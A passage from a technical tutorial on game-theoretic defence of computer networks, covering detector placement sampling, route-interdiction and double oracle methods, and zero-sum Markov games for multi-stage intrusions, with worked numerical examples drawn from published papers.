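Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2p₁₂ = 10/9. The defender should therefore use {1, 2} with probability 5/9, {1, 3} with probability 5/18 and {2, 3} with probability 1/6.

Larger networks have too many placements to solve for the probability of each one, but the defender can sample a placement directly from the coverage probabilities. With two detectors, the defender lays these probabilities end to end along a line of length 2, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and puts the detectors on the hosts whose segments contain u and u + 1. No segment is longer than 1, so the two points never fall on the same host, and each host gets a detector with probability equal to the length of its segment. In the three-host example, the database occupies the line from 0 to 0.83, the mail server from 0.83 to 1.56 and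 the test machine from 1.56 to 2. If u is below 0.56, the detectors go on the database and the mail server, which matches the probability of 5/9 found above for that placement. With k detectors, the points are u, u + 1, and so on up to u + k − 1.

This method never uses more placements than there are hosts, so the strategy is easy to write down, but the placements follow patterns. In the four-target game, with the targets in numerical order, it never covers targets 1 and 2 together or targets 2 and 3 together. An intruder who finds a detector on target 2 knows the other one is on target 4. Shuffling the order of the hosts before each draw spreads the probability over more pairs and leaves the coverage unchanged.

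If an attacker can hit several hosts at once, it also matters which hosts are unprotected at the same time, and each host's coverage probability doesn't record this. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives an example of a 20-node network whose value is the sum of the squared sizes of its connected parts. Losing node 1 or node 2 alone lowers this value by 39, but losing both lowers it by 238 because the network splits. Losing nodes 3 and 4 together lowers it by 142, slightly less than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose a defender can protect only one of these two pairs at a time. A defender who adds up the separate losses protects nodes 1 and 2 only 34% of the time, so an attack on that pair causes an expected loss of 157. The right figure is 63%, which reduces the expected loss from that attack to 89.

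Detectors with different capabilities need a more careful method. Suppose detector X can run on hosts A, B and C, but detector Y can run only on B and C, and the defender wants these probabilities:

| | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Detector Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the defender drew each detector's position separately, both would land on B 18% of the time, and B would have a detector on only 72% of draws instead of the intended 90%. The defender has to draw the positions jointly:

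- X on A and Y on B with probability 0.4
- X on A and Y on C with probability 0.1
- X on B and Y on C with probability 0.3
- X on C and Y on B with probability 0.2.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) show in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* that such a joint draw always exists. They use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, by which any table of probabilities whose rows and columns each add up to at most 1 is a mixture of tables of zeros and ones with the same property. Each table of zeros and ones is a placement with at most one host per detector and one detector per host. An algorithm can find the mixture in polynomial time, so games in which each detector covers one host are easy to solve even when the detectors differ.

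### Detectors that cover several hosts at once

A network detector may see traffic to several hosts. If the defender chooses a probability for each set of hosts a detector can cover, adding up the probabilities of the sets that include a host can overstate that host's coverage. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, one resource can cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the other can cover targets 1 and 4 or targets 2 and 3. If each resource uses each of its options half the time, the probabilities for every target add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But the two resources always overlap on one target and leave another open, so the true coverage is at most 0.75 on average. If each target is worth 10, the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee is 2.5, not 0.

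Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the defender's best strategy:

| Targets each resource can cover at once | Identical resources | Resources with different capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The NP-hard cases remain NP-hard in zero-sum games. When a resource can cover three targets at once, the proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a target, each resource can cover any one of the sets, and there is one resource for every three elements. The defender can cover every target with certainty only if an exact cover exists, so a fast algorithm for solving the game would also solve the covering problem quickly.

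Overlapping detector coverage causes this difficulty. If the network consists of separate segments and each detector watches one whole segment, the defender can use one coverage probability per segment, and the game is as easy to solve as one with single hosts.

### Attackers who choose a route

An intruder crossing a network must choose a route, and a network with a few dozen links can have millions of routes. Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood showed in 1995 that the defender doesn't need to list the routes in the simplest version of this game.

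Suppose the defender can inspect one link at a time and always catches an intruder who uses that link. Suppose also that every route to the data store crosses at least one of three particular links, and that no smaller set of links has this property. These three links are a minimum cut. If the defender inspects each of them a third of the time, every route has at least a one-in-three chance of detection.

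The intruder can keep the probability of detection from exceeding that figure. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a network whose minimum cut has three links has three routes that share no link. An intruder who picks one of these routes at random meets the inspected link at most a third of the time, wherever the defender places the inspection. The two bounds are equal, so both strategies are optimal. With two inspections at a time, the same argument gives a detection probability of two thirds.

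The method also works with imperfect detectors. If an inspection of link e catches an intruder there with probability p(e), the link is given a capacity of 1/p(e), and F is the largest flow from the entry point to the target. The defender catches the intruder with probability 1/F by inspecting each link of the minimum cut with probability 1/(p(e)F). For detection rates of 100%, 80% and 50% on the three links, the capacities are 1, 1.25 and 2. If these links are still the minimum cut, F is 4.25 and the defender catches 23.5% of intruders. The inspection probabilities are 24%, 29% and 47%, so the defender inspects the link with the weakest detection most often.

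In 2003, Murali Kodialam and T. V. Lakshman applied the same idea to packet sampling, where the defender inspects a fraction of the traffic on many links at once. Suppose the three links of the cut carry 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 packets a second, and no other cut carries less in total. If the defender can inspect 5,000 packets a second, sampling 5% of the traffic on each link gives a malicious packet at least a 5% chance of inspection on any route. Splitting the budget equally would be worse, because the sampling rate on the busiest link would fall to 3.3% and the attacker would use that link.

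The attacker again has a matching strategy, which is to choose routes at random so that the chance of using any link is at most that link's traffic divided by 100,000. If the defender samples s packets a second on a link with traffic f, the chance of catching the attacker's packet there is at most (s/f) × (f/100,000), or s/100,000. Over all links, the total is at most 5,000/100,000, or 5%.

That figure is for one packet. If an attack takes 20 packets and the defender can recognise it from any one of them, independent sampling at 5% catches the attack 64% of the time. The model also assumes that the attacker controls the route, which is true of an intruder who moves from machine to machine but usually not of a sender on the internet.

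These solutions assume that every successful attack does the same damage. In *urban network security games*, the attacker's gain depends on which target they reach. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* describes the zero-sum version, in which any defender resource on the attacker's path stops the attack. A single minimum cut is not enough here because the defender has to trade off cuts around different targets.

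### The double oracle method

The double oracle method solves a large game by working with a small part of it. Wang and Shroff describe it as a generalisation of column generation, a standard technique for linear programs with too many variables to write down. For a zero-sum game, it has four steps:

1. Choose a short list of placements and a short list of attacks.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only these lists.
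3. Search all placements for the defender's best response to the attacker's strategy in the small game, and search all attacks for the attacker's best response to the defender's strategy.
4. If either player does better than the value of the small game, add the new strategy to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose an intruder must pass through 20 stages and can take the upper or lower link at each, so there are 1,048,576 routes. The defender has one perfect detector for the 40 links, and a successful intrusion causes a loss of 10. The method starts with the detector on the upper link of stage 1 and a route that uses only upper links.

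| Round | Placements listed | Routes listed | Value of the small game | Loss after defender's best response | Loss after attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper link, stage 1 | All upper | 0 | 0 | 10 (all lower) |
| 2 | Upper link, stage 1 | All upper, all lower | 10 | 0 (lower link, stage 1) | 10 |
| 3 | Both links, stage 1 | All upper, all lower | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In round 3, each player chooses between their two listed strategies with equal probability. The attacker's best response out of all 1,048,576 routes causes a loss of 5, so the defender's strategy guarantees a loss of at most 5. The defender's best response out of all 40 links also leaves a loss of 5, so the attacker's strategy guarantees a loss of at least 5. As with the two linear programs, the matching bounds prove that these strategies are optimal in the full game, even though the lists contain only two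 routes and two placements.

Both searches are quick in this example. The detector is on only one link at a time, so the chances of meeting it on the different links of a route add up, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the smallest total. The defender's best response is the link with the largest total probability across the listed routes that use it. The method always finishes, because the lists only grow and the game is finite, but in other games it may have to list almost every strategy first.

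The searches in step 3 can be hard. Wang and Shroff prove that, for a broad class of zero-sum security games, finding an equilibrium and finding the defender's best placement for given rewards reduce to each other in polynomial time. If finding that placement is NP-hard, finding an equilibrium is also hard in the worst case, however the search is organised.

### When hidden placements make routes hard to compare

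Lin and colleagues study one such game, in which the defender chooses a type of sensor for each link and whether to process its data locally or on a server, within limits on cost, server load and false alarms. The attacker can take one route to each of several targets.

If the attacker sees the actual placement, finding the best route is easy. Let p(e) be the probability that the sensor on link e detects the intruder. The chance of passing undetected is the product of 1 − p(e) over the links of the route. Taking −log(1 − p(e)) as the length of each link turns the product into a sum, so the shortest route has the best chance of passing undetected.

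If the attacker knows only the probabilities, this method breaks down. Take a network with two stages, each with an upper and a lower link, and two perfect sensors. Half the time the defender puts both sensors on the upper links, and half the time both on the lower links. A route that stays on the same side gets through half the time, but a route that changes sides always meets a sensor. No set of link lengths can represent this. To give the all-upper and all-lower routes a 50% chance, every link must have a positive chance of letting the intruder pass. But then the routes that change sides would also have a positive chance, when their true chance is zero. (The defender would do better to put both sensors at the same stage and catch everyone, but a double oracle method has to evaluate poor strategies on the way to good ones.)

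Lin and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends beyond this method. Finding the attacker's best route against a listed mixture of placements is NP-hard, even for a single route. Finding the defender's best placement against a listed mixture of attacks is also NP-hard, and includes the problem of choosing a few links to intercept as many routes as possible. Computing the defender's best mixed commitment is NP-hard too.

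They therefore use heuristics for the best responses. For the defender, the RADAR algorithm starts with the strongest sensor on every link, which usually breaks the resource limits. It then downgrades sensors one step at a time, giving priority to changes that free up more of the scarce resources for less loss of payoff. Once the placement is within the limits, it tries upgrades and swaps until none helps.

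They propose attacker routes in two ways and then calculate each route's true chance of success. The first method takes the best route against each placement in the mixture. Used alone, it included the attacker's best response in only 53.8% of comparisons, because the route that is best on average may not be best against any particular placement. The second method averages the logarithmic lengths over the placements and finds the shortest routes, which raised the figure to 92.9% with one candidate per target. Using both methods, with eight candidates per target from the second, raised it to 99.2%.

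The tests used networks of four to eight vertices, small enough to solve exactly. When the attacker sees the placement, RADAR fell short of the optimum by an average of 3.64% of the range between the defender's best and worst payoffs over 3,500 cases. It found the optimum in 47.3% of cases, but its worst shortfall was 48.36%. A greedy method that starts with no sensors and adds them one by one fell short by 42.85% on average. In the eight-vertex networks, RADAR evaluated about 412 placements per case, compared with about 56,800 for exhaustive search.

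For mixed strategies, Lin and colleagues used these heuristics in a method similar to the double oracle. Across 500 runs each, the defender's payoff differed from that of the fully solved game by an average of 0.466% for the Nash equilibrium and 0.433% for the Stackelberg solution. The largest differences were 15.69% and 4.34%, respectively.

The 15.69% case shows the danger of relying on the stopping test. The heuristics found no improvement for either player, yet the payoff was far from that of the fully solved game. The full game may have more than one equilibrium, or the search may have missed a better placement, and the test can't distinguish between these. Finding no improvement proves that the answer is a Nash equilibrium only if the best responses are exact. A Stackelberg solution needs an even longer check, because an attack missing from the list might lead to a different commitment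 that is better for the defender.

The small average gaps are encouraging for networks of this size, but extrapolating them to a network with hundreds of hosts would be risky. On randomly generated ten-vertex networks, the Nash version finished only 87 of 100 runs, and there was no exact answer to compare with. The published records also omit how the researchers generated the payoffs and chose the baseline resource limits, so others can't fully reproduce the results.

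### Choosing positions and schedules together

A defender who buys fixed sensors must decide where to install them before randomising how they are used. Bhargav and colleagues treat these as nested problems. For any set of positions, they use multiplicative weights to approximate the value of the game in which the defender randomises the sensors' directions. They then choose positions greedily, adding at each step the sensor and location that raise this value the most.

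Greedy methods are reliable when each sensor adds less as the number of sensors grows, a property called submodularity. The value of a security game isn't always submodular. Suppose an intruder can take one of two routes. Sensor A catches 80% of intruders on route 1, sensor B catches 80% on route 2, and sensor C watches both routes but catches only 20%. A or B alone catches no one because the intruder takes the other route, so the greedy method picks C first. Adding A or B to C doesn't help, because the intruder takes the route that only C watches. The two sensors the greedy method picks therefore catch 20% of intruders, while A and B together would catch 80%.

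Bhargav and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for such cases. If v is the value of the game and B is the number of sensors, then

v(greedy) ≥ ½ [v(best) − (B − 1)ε],

where ε is the most that a sensor's contribution can rise when other sensors are already in place. If the sensors are identical, the factor of ½ improves to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The difficulty is ε. The proven upper limit on it is twice the sum of the B largest contributions that individual sensors can make, and v(best) can't exceed that sum. With this limit in place of ε, the right side is negative for any budget of two or more sensors, and v can never be negative anyway. The guarantee is therefore useful only where the true ε is much smaller. Bhargav and colleagues estimate that it is in their simulations.

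Those simulations used a 19 × 19 grid divided into nine rooms, with 50 possible intruder routes and 14 candidate sensor positions. Each sensor could point in four directions and had a random detection rate between 20% and 80%. In tests with up to five sensors, the greedy method reached 92% of the best possible value on average and found the optimum in more than half the cases. Bhargav and colleagues measure payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so if the best arrangement always missed 5% of intruders, one with 92% of its value would miss about 6.4%.

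Choosing both positions and directions by these methods gave a higher value than choosing either or both at random. The scheduling algorithm was much faster than solving a linear program, although the solver's licence limited that comparison to 2,000 strategies, and so to at most five sensors.

The list of 50 routes is a weaker point, because the defender's strategy guarantees nothing against an intruder who uses a route outside that list. Extra routes would be easy to find with these payoffs. Average logarithms add up along a route, so the intruder's best response is a shortest path through the whole grid, which a double oracle method could add to the list. Lin and colleagues use the same averaged lengths to propose routes, and in their small networks the shortest path was usually also the route with the highest probability of escaping detection.

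## Modelling a multi-stage attack as a zero-sum Markov game

In the route games, the defender chooses one placement and the intruder has to get past it from start to finish. A Markov game lets the defender move detectors between steps. It describes the attack as a series of one-shot games, in which the outcome of each affects which one the players face next. It has five parts:

- states, each recording what matters for the rest of the attack, such as which machines the intruder controls
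- actions for each player in each state
- a loss L(s, d, a) to the defender when the players choose actions d and a in state s
- a transition probability P(s′ | s, d, a), the chance that the next state is s′
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of a loss with each further step.

In every round, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The defender tries to minimise the expected total loss, with a loss t rounds ahead multiplied by γᵗ. In the zero-sum version, the attacker tries to maximise the same total.

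Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Instead of using a discount factor, Shapley gave the game some chance of stopping after every round, whatever the players do, as Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance at each step that the intrusion ends for an outside reason, such as a routine reinstallation of the server. The chance of stopping also keeps the expected total loss finite, since a defender who can lose at most 10 per step can expect to lose at most 100 overall.

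### Shapley's equation

Let V(s) be the expected total loss from state s onwards when both players play optimally. Anyone who knew V for every state could write each state as an ordinary table of losses and solve it with the linear programs for one-shot games. Each cell would contain the immediate loss plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next. Shapley's equation requires the value of that table to be V(s) itself:

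V(s) = minₓ maxₐ Σ_d x(d) [L(s, d, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, d, a) V(s′)].

Here x(d) is the probability that the defender chooses action d, and the table of bracketed numbers is the stage game of state s.

Only one list of values can satisfy the equation in all states. Suppose two lists did, and the largest difference between them in any state was δ. Corresponding cells in their stage games would then differ by at most γδ. The value of a zero-sum game changes by no more than the largest change in any cell, so the two lists would also differ by at most γδ. Since γ is less than 1, δ must be zero.

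To see that these numbers are the defender's losses, suppose the defender plays the minimax strategy of each stage game. Whatever the attacker does, the sum of the discounted losses so far and the discounted value of the current state can't rise on average from one round to the next, because the stage game already includes both the loss and the next state's value. The sum starts at V(s), and the discounted value of the current state shrinks to zero, so the expected total loss is at most V(s). The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the attacker can guarantee an expected loss of at least V(s).

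The defender therefore needs only one mixed strategy for each state, to use whenever the game reaches that state, by whatever path. Game theorists call such a strategy stationary.

### A two-step attack

Suppose an intruder starts in state 1 with two options, Web and Jump. Web is an exploit against a web server that causes a loss of 4 and ends the game. Jump causes a loss of only 1 but takes the intruder to state 2, an inner network. There the intruder can choose between two exploits, each of which causes a loss of 10 and ends the game. At each step, the defender has one detector, which can watch one of the two options. Catching the intruder ends the game with no further loss.

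State 2 is easy to solve because nothing follows it. The defender watches each exploit half the time, so V(2) = 5. In state 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, an undetected Jump costs 1 now and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 later:

| Detector on | Attacker chooses Web | Attacker chooses Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 0 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 |
| Jump | 4 | 0 |

A defender who treats the first step as a separate game counts a loss of 1 where the table has 5.5. This defender watches Jump with probability p, chosen so that 4p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.2 and an apparent expected loss of 0.8. An attacker who thinks further ahead will always jump and will get through 80% of the time, so the real expected loss is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4.

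The Markov solution instead sets 4p equal to 5.5(1 − p), which gives p = 11/19 (about 0.58) and a loss of 44/19 (about 2.32). The attacker can guarantee this loss by choosing Web with probability 11/19 and Jump with probability 8/19. The defender roughly halves the worst-case loss without extra detectors by watching a step that does little damage in itself.

The answer is not very sensitive to the discount factor. A defender who used 0.5 when the correct value was 0.9 would watch Jump 47% of the time and could lose 2.93, much less than the 4.4 they could lose by ignoring the second step altogether.

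One could also write this attack as a one-shot game in which each player chooses a complete plan. But with two options at each of 20 steps, each player would have more than a million plans, while the Markov game needs only twenty 2×2 tables.

The defender could solve the two-step attack backwards because the game never returns to an earlier state. Suppose instead that an undetected exploit in state 2 fails half the time and leaves the intruder free to try again. The expected loss from an unwatched exploit is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V(2), and the detector halves it, so

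V(2) = ½ [5 + 0.45 V(2)].

This gives V(2) = 3.23. When many states lead to one another, the defender has to find all their values together, usually by repeated approximation.

### A budget shared over time

In the two-step attack, the defender has a fresh detector at each step. But some resources, such as an outside specialist's hours, run out. The amount left affects the rest of the game, so it has to be part of the state.

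Suppose the defender can switch the detector on only once per attack. State 2 then becomes two states, one with the detector still available, worth 5, and one without it, worth 10. If the defender watches Web and the attacker jumps, the loss is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Saving the detector for the second step is never better than watching Jump, which leads to the same loss if the attacker chooses Web and stops the attack if the attacker jumps. If the defender watches Jump with probability p, the expected loss is 4p against Web and 10(1 − p) against Jump. These are equal when p is 5/7, or about 71%, which gives an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.86.

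Game theorists studied shared budgets of this kind long before they were applied to computer networks. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events that might be nuclear tests banned by treaty. In a network, the inspector could be a team that can run a thorough check on only m of the next n nights. An intruder wants to steal data on one of those nights and can see, after each night, whether a check took place. The defender loses 1 if the theft happens on an unchecked night and nothing if it happens on a checked night.

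The state is the pair (n, m), the nights and checks that remain. With no checks left the loss is certain, so V(n, 0) = 1. With a check for every night it is impossible, so V(n, n) = 0. The first case in between is two nights and one check:

| First night | Attacker steals | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 0 | V(1, 0) = 1 |
| No check | 1 | V(1, 1) = 0 |

The defender checks with probability 1/2, and V(2, 1) = 1/2. With three nights and one check, the loss from waiting is V(2, 0) = 1 after a check and V(2, 1) = 1/2 otherwise. If the defender checks with probability p, stealing causes an expected loss of 1 − p and waiting causes p + (1 − p)/2. These are equal at p = 1/3, so V(3, 1) = 2/3. With two checks, the same calculation gives p = 2/3 and V(3, 2) = 1/3.

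These cases suggest that the defender should check with probability m/n and that V(n, m) = 1 − m/n. To prove it, assume that the formula holds for n − 1 nights. Stealing tonight causes an expected loss of 1 − m/n. Waiting causes

(m/n) × (n − m)/(n − 1) + ((n − m)/n) × (n − 1 − m)/(n − 1) = (n − m)/n,

which is the same. The attacker can guarantee this loss by choosing the night of the theft uniformly at random, so neither player can do better.

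The defender gets the same result by picking m of the n nights at random in advance. Ferguson and Melolidakis note in *On the Inspection Game* that counting the checks therefore doesn't help the intruder in this version of the game.

That result depends on the payoffs. Suppose the defender gains 1 and the intruder loses 1 if the intruder is caught, and the intruder may choose not to steal. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula that covers this case. With two nights and one check, the defender now checks on the first night with probability only 1/3, and its expected loss falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An unused check is more valuable here because it deters theft completely on the last night.

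In another variant, from Ferguson and Melolidakis, a polluter has a truckload of waste to dispose of each day. Legal disposal costs half as much as being caught dumping, and a polluter who is caught can dump again. An inspector with one inspection for 20 days should use it on the first day with probability one half, because any lower probability would make dumping cheaper than legal disposal that day. How quickly to use a limited number of inspections thus depends on whether the opponent will act once or every day, and on whether they can continue after being caught.

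### From an attack graph to four states

Chowdhary and colleagues apply the Markov game to their three-server cloud network. They divide the attack graph into states that don't overlap, so the model never counts an exploit twice, and that together cover every relevant point, so the model leaves out no known route to the goal. Treating the whole graph as one state would also meet both conditions.

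The four states represent the intruder's progress: a foothold on the directory server, full control of it, control of the web server (which the intruder can skip), and control of the file server, which ends the game with a large loss for the defender. An unmonitored exploit on the directory server succeeds half the time, based on its CVSS exploitability score. If it fails, the intruder stays in the same state and can try again.

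With a discount factor of 0.8, the best policy for the defender is as follows:

| Intruder's position | Monitor nothing | Monitor directory server | Monitor web server | Monitor file server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold on the directory server | 40.4% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Control of the directory server | 0% | – | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Control of the web server | 0% | – | – | 100% |

Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that a defender can favour performance near the entry points but should put security first near the goal. This advice depends on the monitoring costs in their payoffs. When the number of detectors for each step is fixed and there are no running costs, as in the two-step attack, the defender gains nothing by leaving a detector off.

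Accounting for future losses changes the second state's policy only slightly. Solved as a one-shot game, that state's payoff table gave 50% for the web server, 45% for the file server and 5% for monitoring nothing. Adding future losses moves that 5% to the web server and leaves the file server almost unchanged. In the two-step attack, the same correction nearly tripled the coverage of Jump, because that step had a low immediate loss but led to a much larger one. The file server in Chowdhary and colleagues' table already has a high immediate loss, so even a one-shot defender protects it.

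The minimax policy gives the defender a better value than two simpler policies. The first uses the best fixed placement in each state. The second chooses among all the defender's actions, including monitoring nothing, with equal probability. The advantage is larger at discount factors near 0.85 than near 0.5, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to the loss in the final state.

These gains are calculated within the model. The minimax policy has the lowest worst-case loss by definition, so the comparison can only measure the size of the gap, which depends partly on which policies are chosen for comparison. In the one-shot version of the second state, the defender can lose up to 10 with any fixed action and up to 4.33 by choosing equally among all three. Monitoring one of the two servers, chosen with equal probability, limits the loss to 2.5, compared with 2.35 for the best strategy.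 Most of the gain over the uniform policy in this one-shot game therefore comes from no longer leaving both servers unmonitored a third of the time, an improvement the defender could make without game theory.

Their larger example uses machine images from a competition in which student teams defend networks against experienced hackers. The hackers enter through the firewall, take over Windows machines and copy data from a file server. Chowdhary and colleagues examine one state of this attack, with five known flaws and a detector for each. To limit the load on that part of the network, the defender runs only two detectors at a time, which allows ten placements. The minimax policy again gives the defender a better value than choosing placements at random. The researchers write that it ensures a high detection rate, but they report the defender's value in the game, not how many attacks the detectors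 caught.

The limit of two detectors applies only to this state. It prevents a policy from putting all the detectors on one subnet, which Chowdhary and colleagues criticise in earlier work, but it doesn't cap the total number. A defender with a single pool of licences or analysts would need to include the shared budget in the state.

*Adaptive MTD Security using Markov Game Modeling*, a follow-up by Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, reports that when the defender protects half of the vulnerable states, the attacker's reward is 30 against the game-theoretic policy and about 65 against a naive one. These rewards are again computed in the game, so the difference between them is not a measured reduction in damage.

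### How earlier models chose the states

The modeller's hardest decision is what to record in a state. In *Game Strategies in Network Security* (2002; journal version 2005), Lye and Wing model a network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. For each machine, the state lists the programs running, whether an intruder has taken over an account and whether data has been stolen or damaged. It also includes the traffic on four links. This allows about four billion states, of which they use 18 to describe three attacks.

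They chose the transition probabilities by intuition. Most of the payoffs are the minutes an administrator needs to repair the damage, as estimated by the network manager of a university department. Restarting a crashed service takes 10 or 15 minutes. The theft of financial data has no natural repair time, so they assigned it 999, which is likely to dominate the results. The administrator's actions are mostly repairs, such as restoring a website, but they also include installing a tool that detects password sniffers. The attacker's and administrator's payoffs aren't always opposite, so the model is a general-sum game.

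In *A malware detector placement game for intrusion detection*, Schmidt, Alpcan and colleagues (2008) applied a zero-sum Markov game to detector placement. They tested its strategies in an agent-based simulation of a network, comparing static with dynamic placement. A simulation can expose mistakes that a comparison of game values would miss, although the programmers still decide how its attackers behave.

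*Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) defines a state as the set of machines the intruder has compromised. The losses and the chances of a successful attack depend on this set, because losing one machine can make others easier to attack and change how much they matter. A failed attack ends the game 30% of the time, so the model needs no discount factor. After other failed attacks, the intruder may try again, or the defender may restore all the machines, which restarts the game.

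Their example has three machines with effective values of 11, 7 and 22. At the start, an attack on machine 3, the most valuable, succeeds 43% of the time if the machine is unprotected and 23% if it is protected. For machine 1, the figures are 40% and 20%. In a one-shot game with these numbers, the defender would always protect machine 3 and the attacker would attack it anyway, because 23% of 22 is more than 40% of 11.

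In the Markov game, the attacker attacks machine 1 first with probability 0.61 and machine 3 first with probability 0.39. When machine 3 is protected, an attack on machine 1 is more likely to succeed. Success avoids the risk that a failed attack will end the game, and it leaves the most valuable machine still to be taken. The defender protects machine 3 with probability 0.93 and machine 1 with probability 0.07, which is again close to the one-shot policy, although the attacker's policy is very different. The expected total loss is 19.6.

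The state in which the intruder has all three machines has a value of 7.84, which is the expected loss from a second intrusion after the defender restores the network. In each round, the defender restores the network with probability 0.2, the game ends with probability 0.3, and nothing changes with probability 0.5. The restored network has a value of 19.6, so V = 0.2 × 19.6 + 0.5V, which gives V = 7.84. A model that stopped at the first successful intrusion would leave out this loss, because the intruder has nothing left to take until the network is restored.

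Defining states this way gives 2ⁿ states for n machines, or more than a million for 20. Chowdhary and colleagues avoid that growth by grouping parts of the attack graph, but their method ignores differences within each group.

### When the current state is not enough

All these models assume the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions. This assumption can fail when an intruder repeats an exploit. If each unmonitored attempt on the directory server has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. But if the exploit always works on half of the possible server configurations and never on the others, five attempts have the same 50% chance of success as one. A model that treats the attempts as independent would then greatly overstate the danger from a persistent intruder.

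The modeller can restore the Markov property by adding the missing facts to the state, such as whether an earlier attempt failed, which passwords the attacker has stolen, or whether alerts have made the defender suspicious. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so the modeller has to include only facts that would change what the defender does.

### When the defender can't see the state

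Shapley's equation also assumes that both players know the current state, which is the harder assumption to defend in intrusion detection. Under Chowdhary and colleagues' policy, the defender should raise monitoring of the file server from 45% to 100% as soon as the intruder takes the web server, even though the detectors missed the exploit used to take it.

Lye and Wing address part of this problem by giving the administrator no actions in states where a compromised account is invisible. This stops the administrator from using information they don't have, but also from taking precautions. Nguyen and colleagues leave the case where players have incomplete knowledge to future research.

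Sometimes the defender doesn't need to know the state. In the inspection game, the defender can't tell whether a theft has happened on an unchecked night. But if the intruder steals only once, nothing the defender does after the theft matters, so the defender can act as though it hasn't happened yet. Von Stengel extends this to intruders who plan several thefts of different value, in a game that ends when a check catches one. The defender's best probability of checking depends only on the number of nights and checks left. With three nights and one check, allowing the intruder two thefts worth 1 each instead of one raises the expected loss from 2/3 to 1, but the defender still checks with probability 1/3 on the first night.

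The two-step attack is similar if the defender can run a detector in each part of the network at the same time. The outer detector watches Jump with probability 11/19 and the inner detector watches each exploit half the time, so the defender never needs to know where the intruder is.

With one detector for both parts, the defender loses more when it can't see the state. A defender who can see the state moves the detector inwards after a successful Jump and has an expected loss of 2.32. Suppose instead that the defender can't see the state, doesn't know when the attack began, and draws the detector's position from the same distribution at every step. The best distribution puts the detector on Jump 71% of the time, on Web 29%, and never on the inner exploits, because stopping the intruder at the one Jump takes less coverage than guarding two exploits behind it. The expected loss rises to 2.86,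 23% more than under the Markov solution.

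## Solving the Markov game and what it costs

Shapley's equation defines the value of every state, but it doesn't give a procedure for finding these values when an attack can return to earlier states.

### Value iteration

The simplest method is value iteration, which starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats the following sweep:

1. For every state, fill in the stage game, using the current values for future losses.
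2. Solve each stage game with the linear program for one-shot games.
3. Replace each state's value with the value of its stage game.

Once the values have almost stopped changing, the minimax strategies of the last stage games give the defender a policy.

In the state with two exploits worth 10 each and one detector, an undetected exploit fails half the time and leaves the intruder free to try again. The discount factor is 0.9. The first sweep ignores future losses, so the expected loss from an unwatched exploit is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the detector halves that to 2.5. In the second sweep, the expected loss from an unwatched exploit is 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 6.125, and half of that is 3.0625. The next two sweeps give 3.189 and 3.218, and the values approach 3.226. The value after n sweeps is also the expected loss when the intruder has time for only n attempts.

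The method always converges, for the same reason that Shapley's equation has only one solution. If the current state values are off by at most e, each cell of a stage game is off by at most γe. The stage game's value is then also off by at most γe. If the cells rise by at most some amount, the defender can keep the old minimax strategy and lose at most that much more, and if they fall, the attacker can keep the old strategy and gain at most that much less. One sweep therefore reduces the largest error to at most γe, and n sweeps reduce it to at most γⁿe.

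Mathematicians call such a step a contraction. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating a contraction always leads to its single fixed point. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) uses this result as the starting point for faster methods.

Cutting the error a millionfold takes at most 132 sweeps at a discount factor γ of 0.9, 1,375 at 0.99 and 13,809 at 0.999. This bound is roughly 14/(1 − γ), but many games need far fewer sweeps. Ten are enough in the example, where each sweep multiplies the error by 0.225 instead of 0.9 because the detector stops half of the attempts and half of the others succeed and end the game.

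The defender can directly measure how much the values change in each sweep, but not how far they are from the solution. If the last sweep changed no value by more than c, later sweeps can change a value by a total of up to γc + γ²c + … = γc/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, stopping when the changes fall below 0.01 can therefore leave an error of almost 1.

### Attacks that never return to an earlier state

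If an attack can only move forward, the defender can solve each state once, starting from the last, as in the two-step attack. This method is called backward induction.

Suppose the intruder in the earlier example can go on to another host after each successful attack. The hosts are still the database worth 10, the mail server worth 6 and the test machine worth 3. One detector can move to any host between attacks, and it always catches an intruder on the host it watches. The game ends when the intruder is caught. The discount factor is 0.9.

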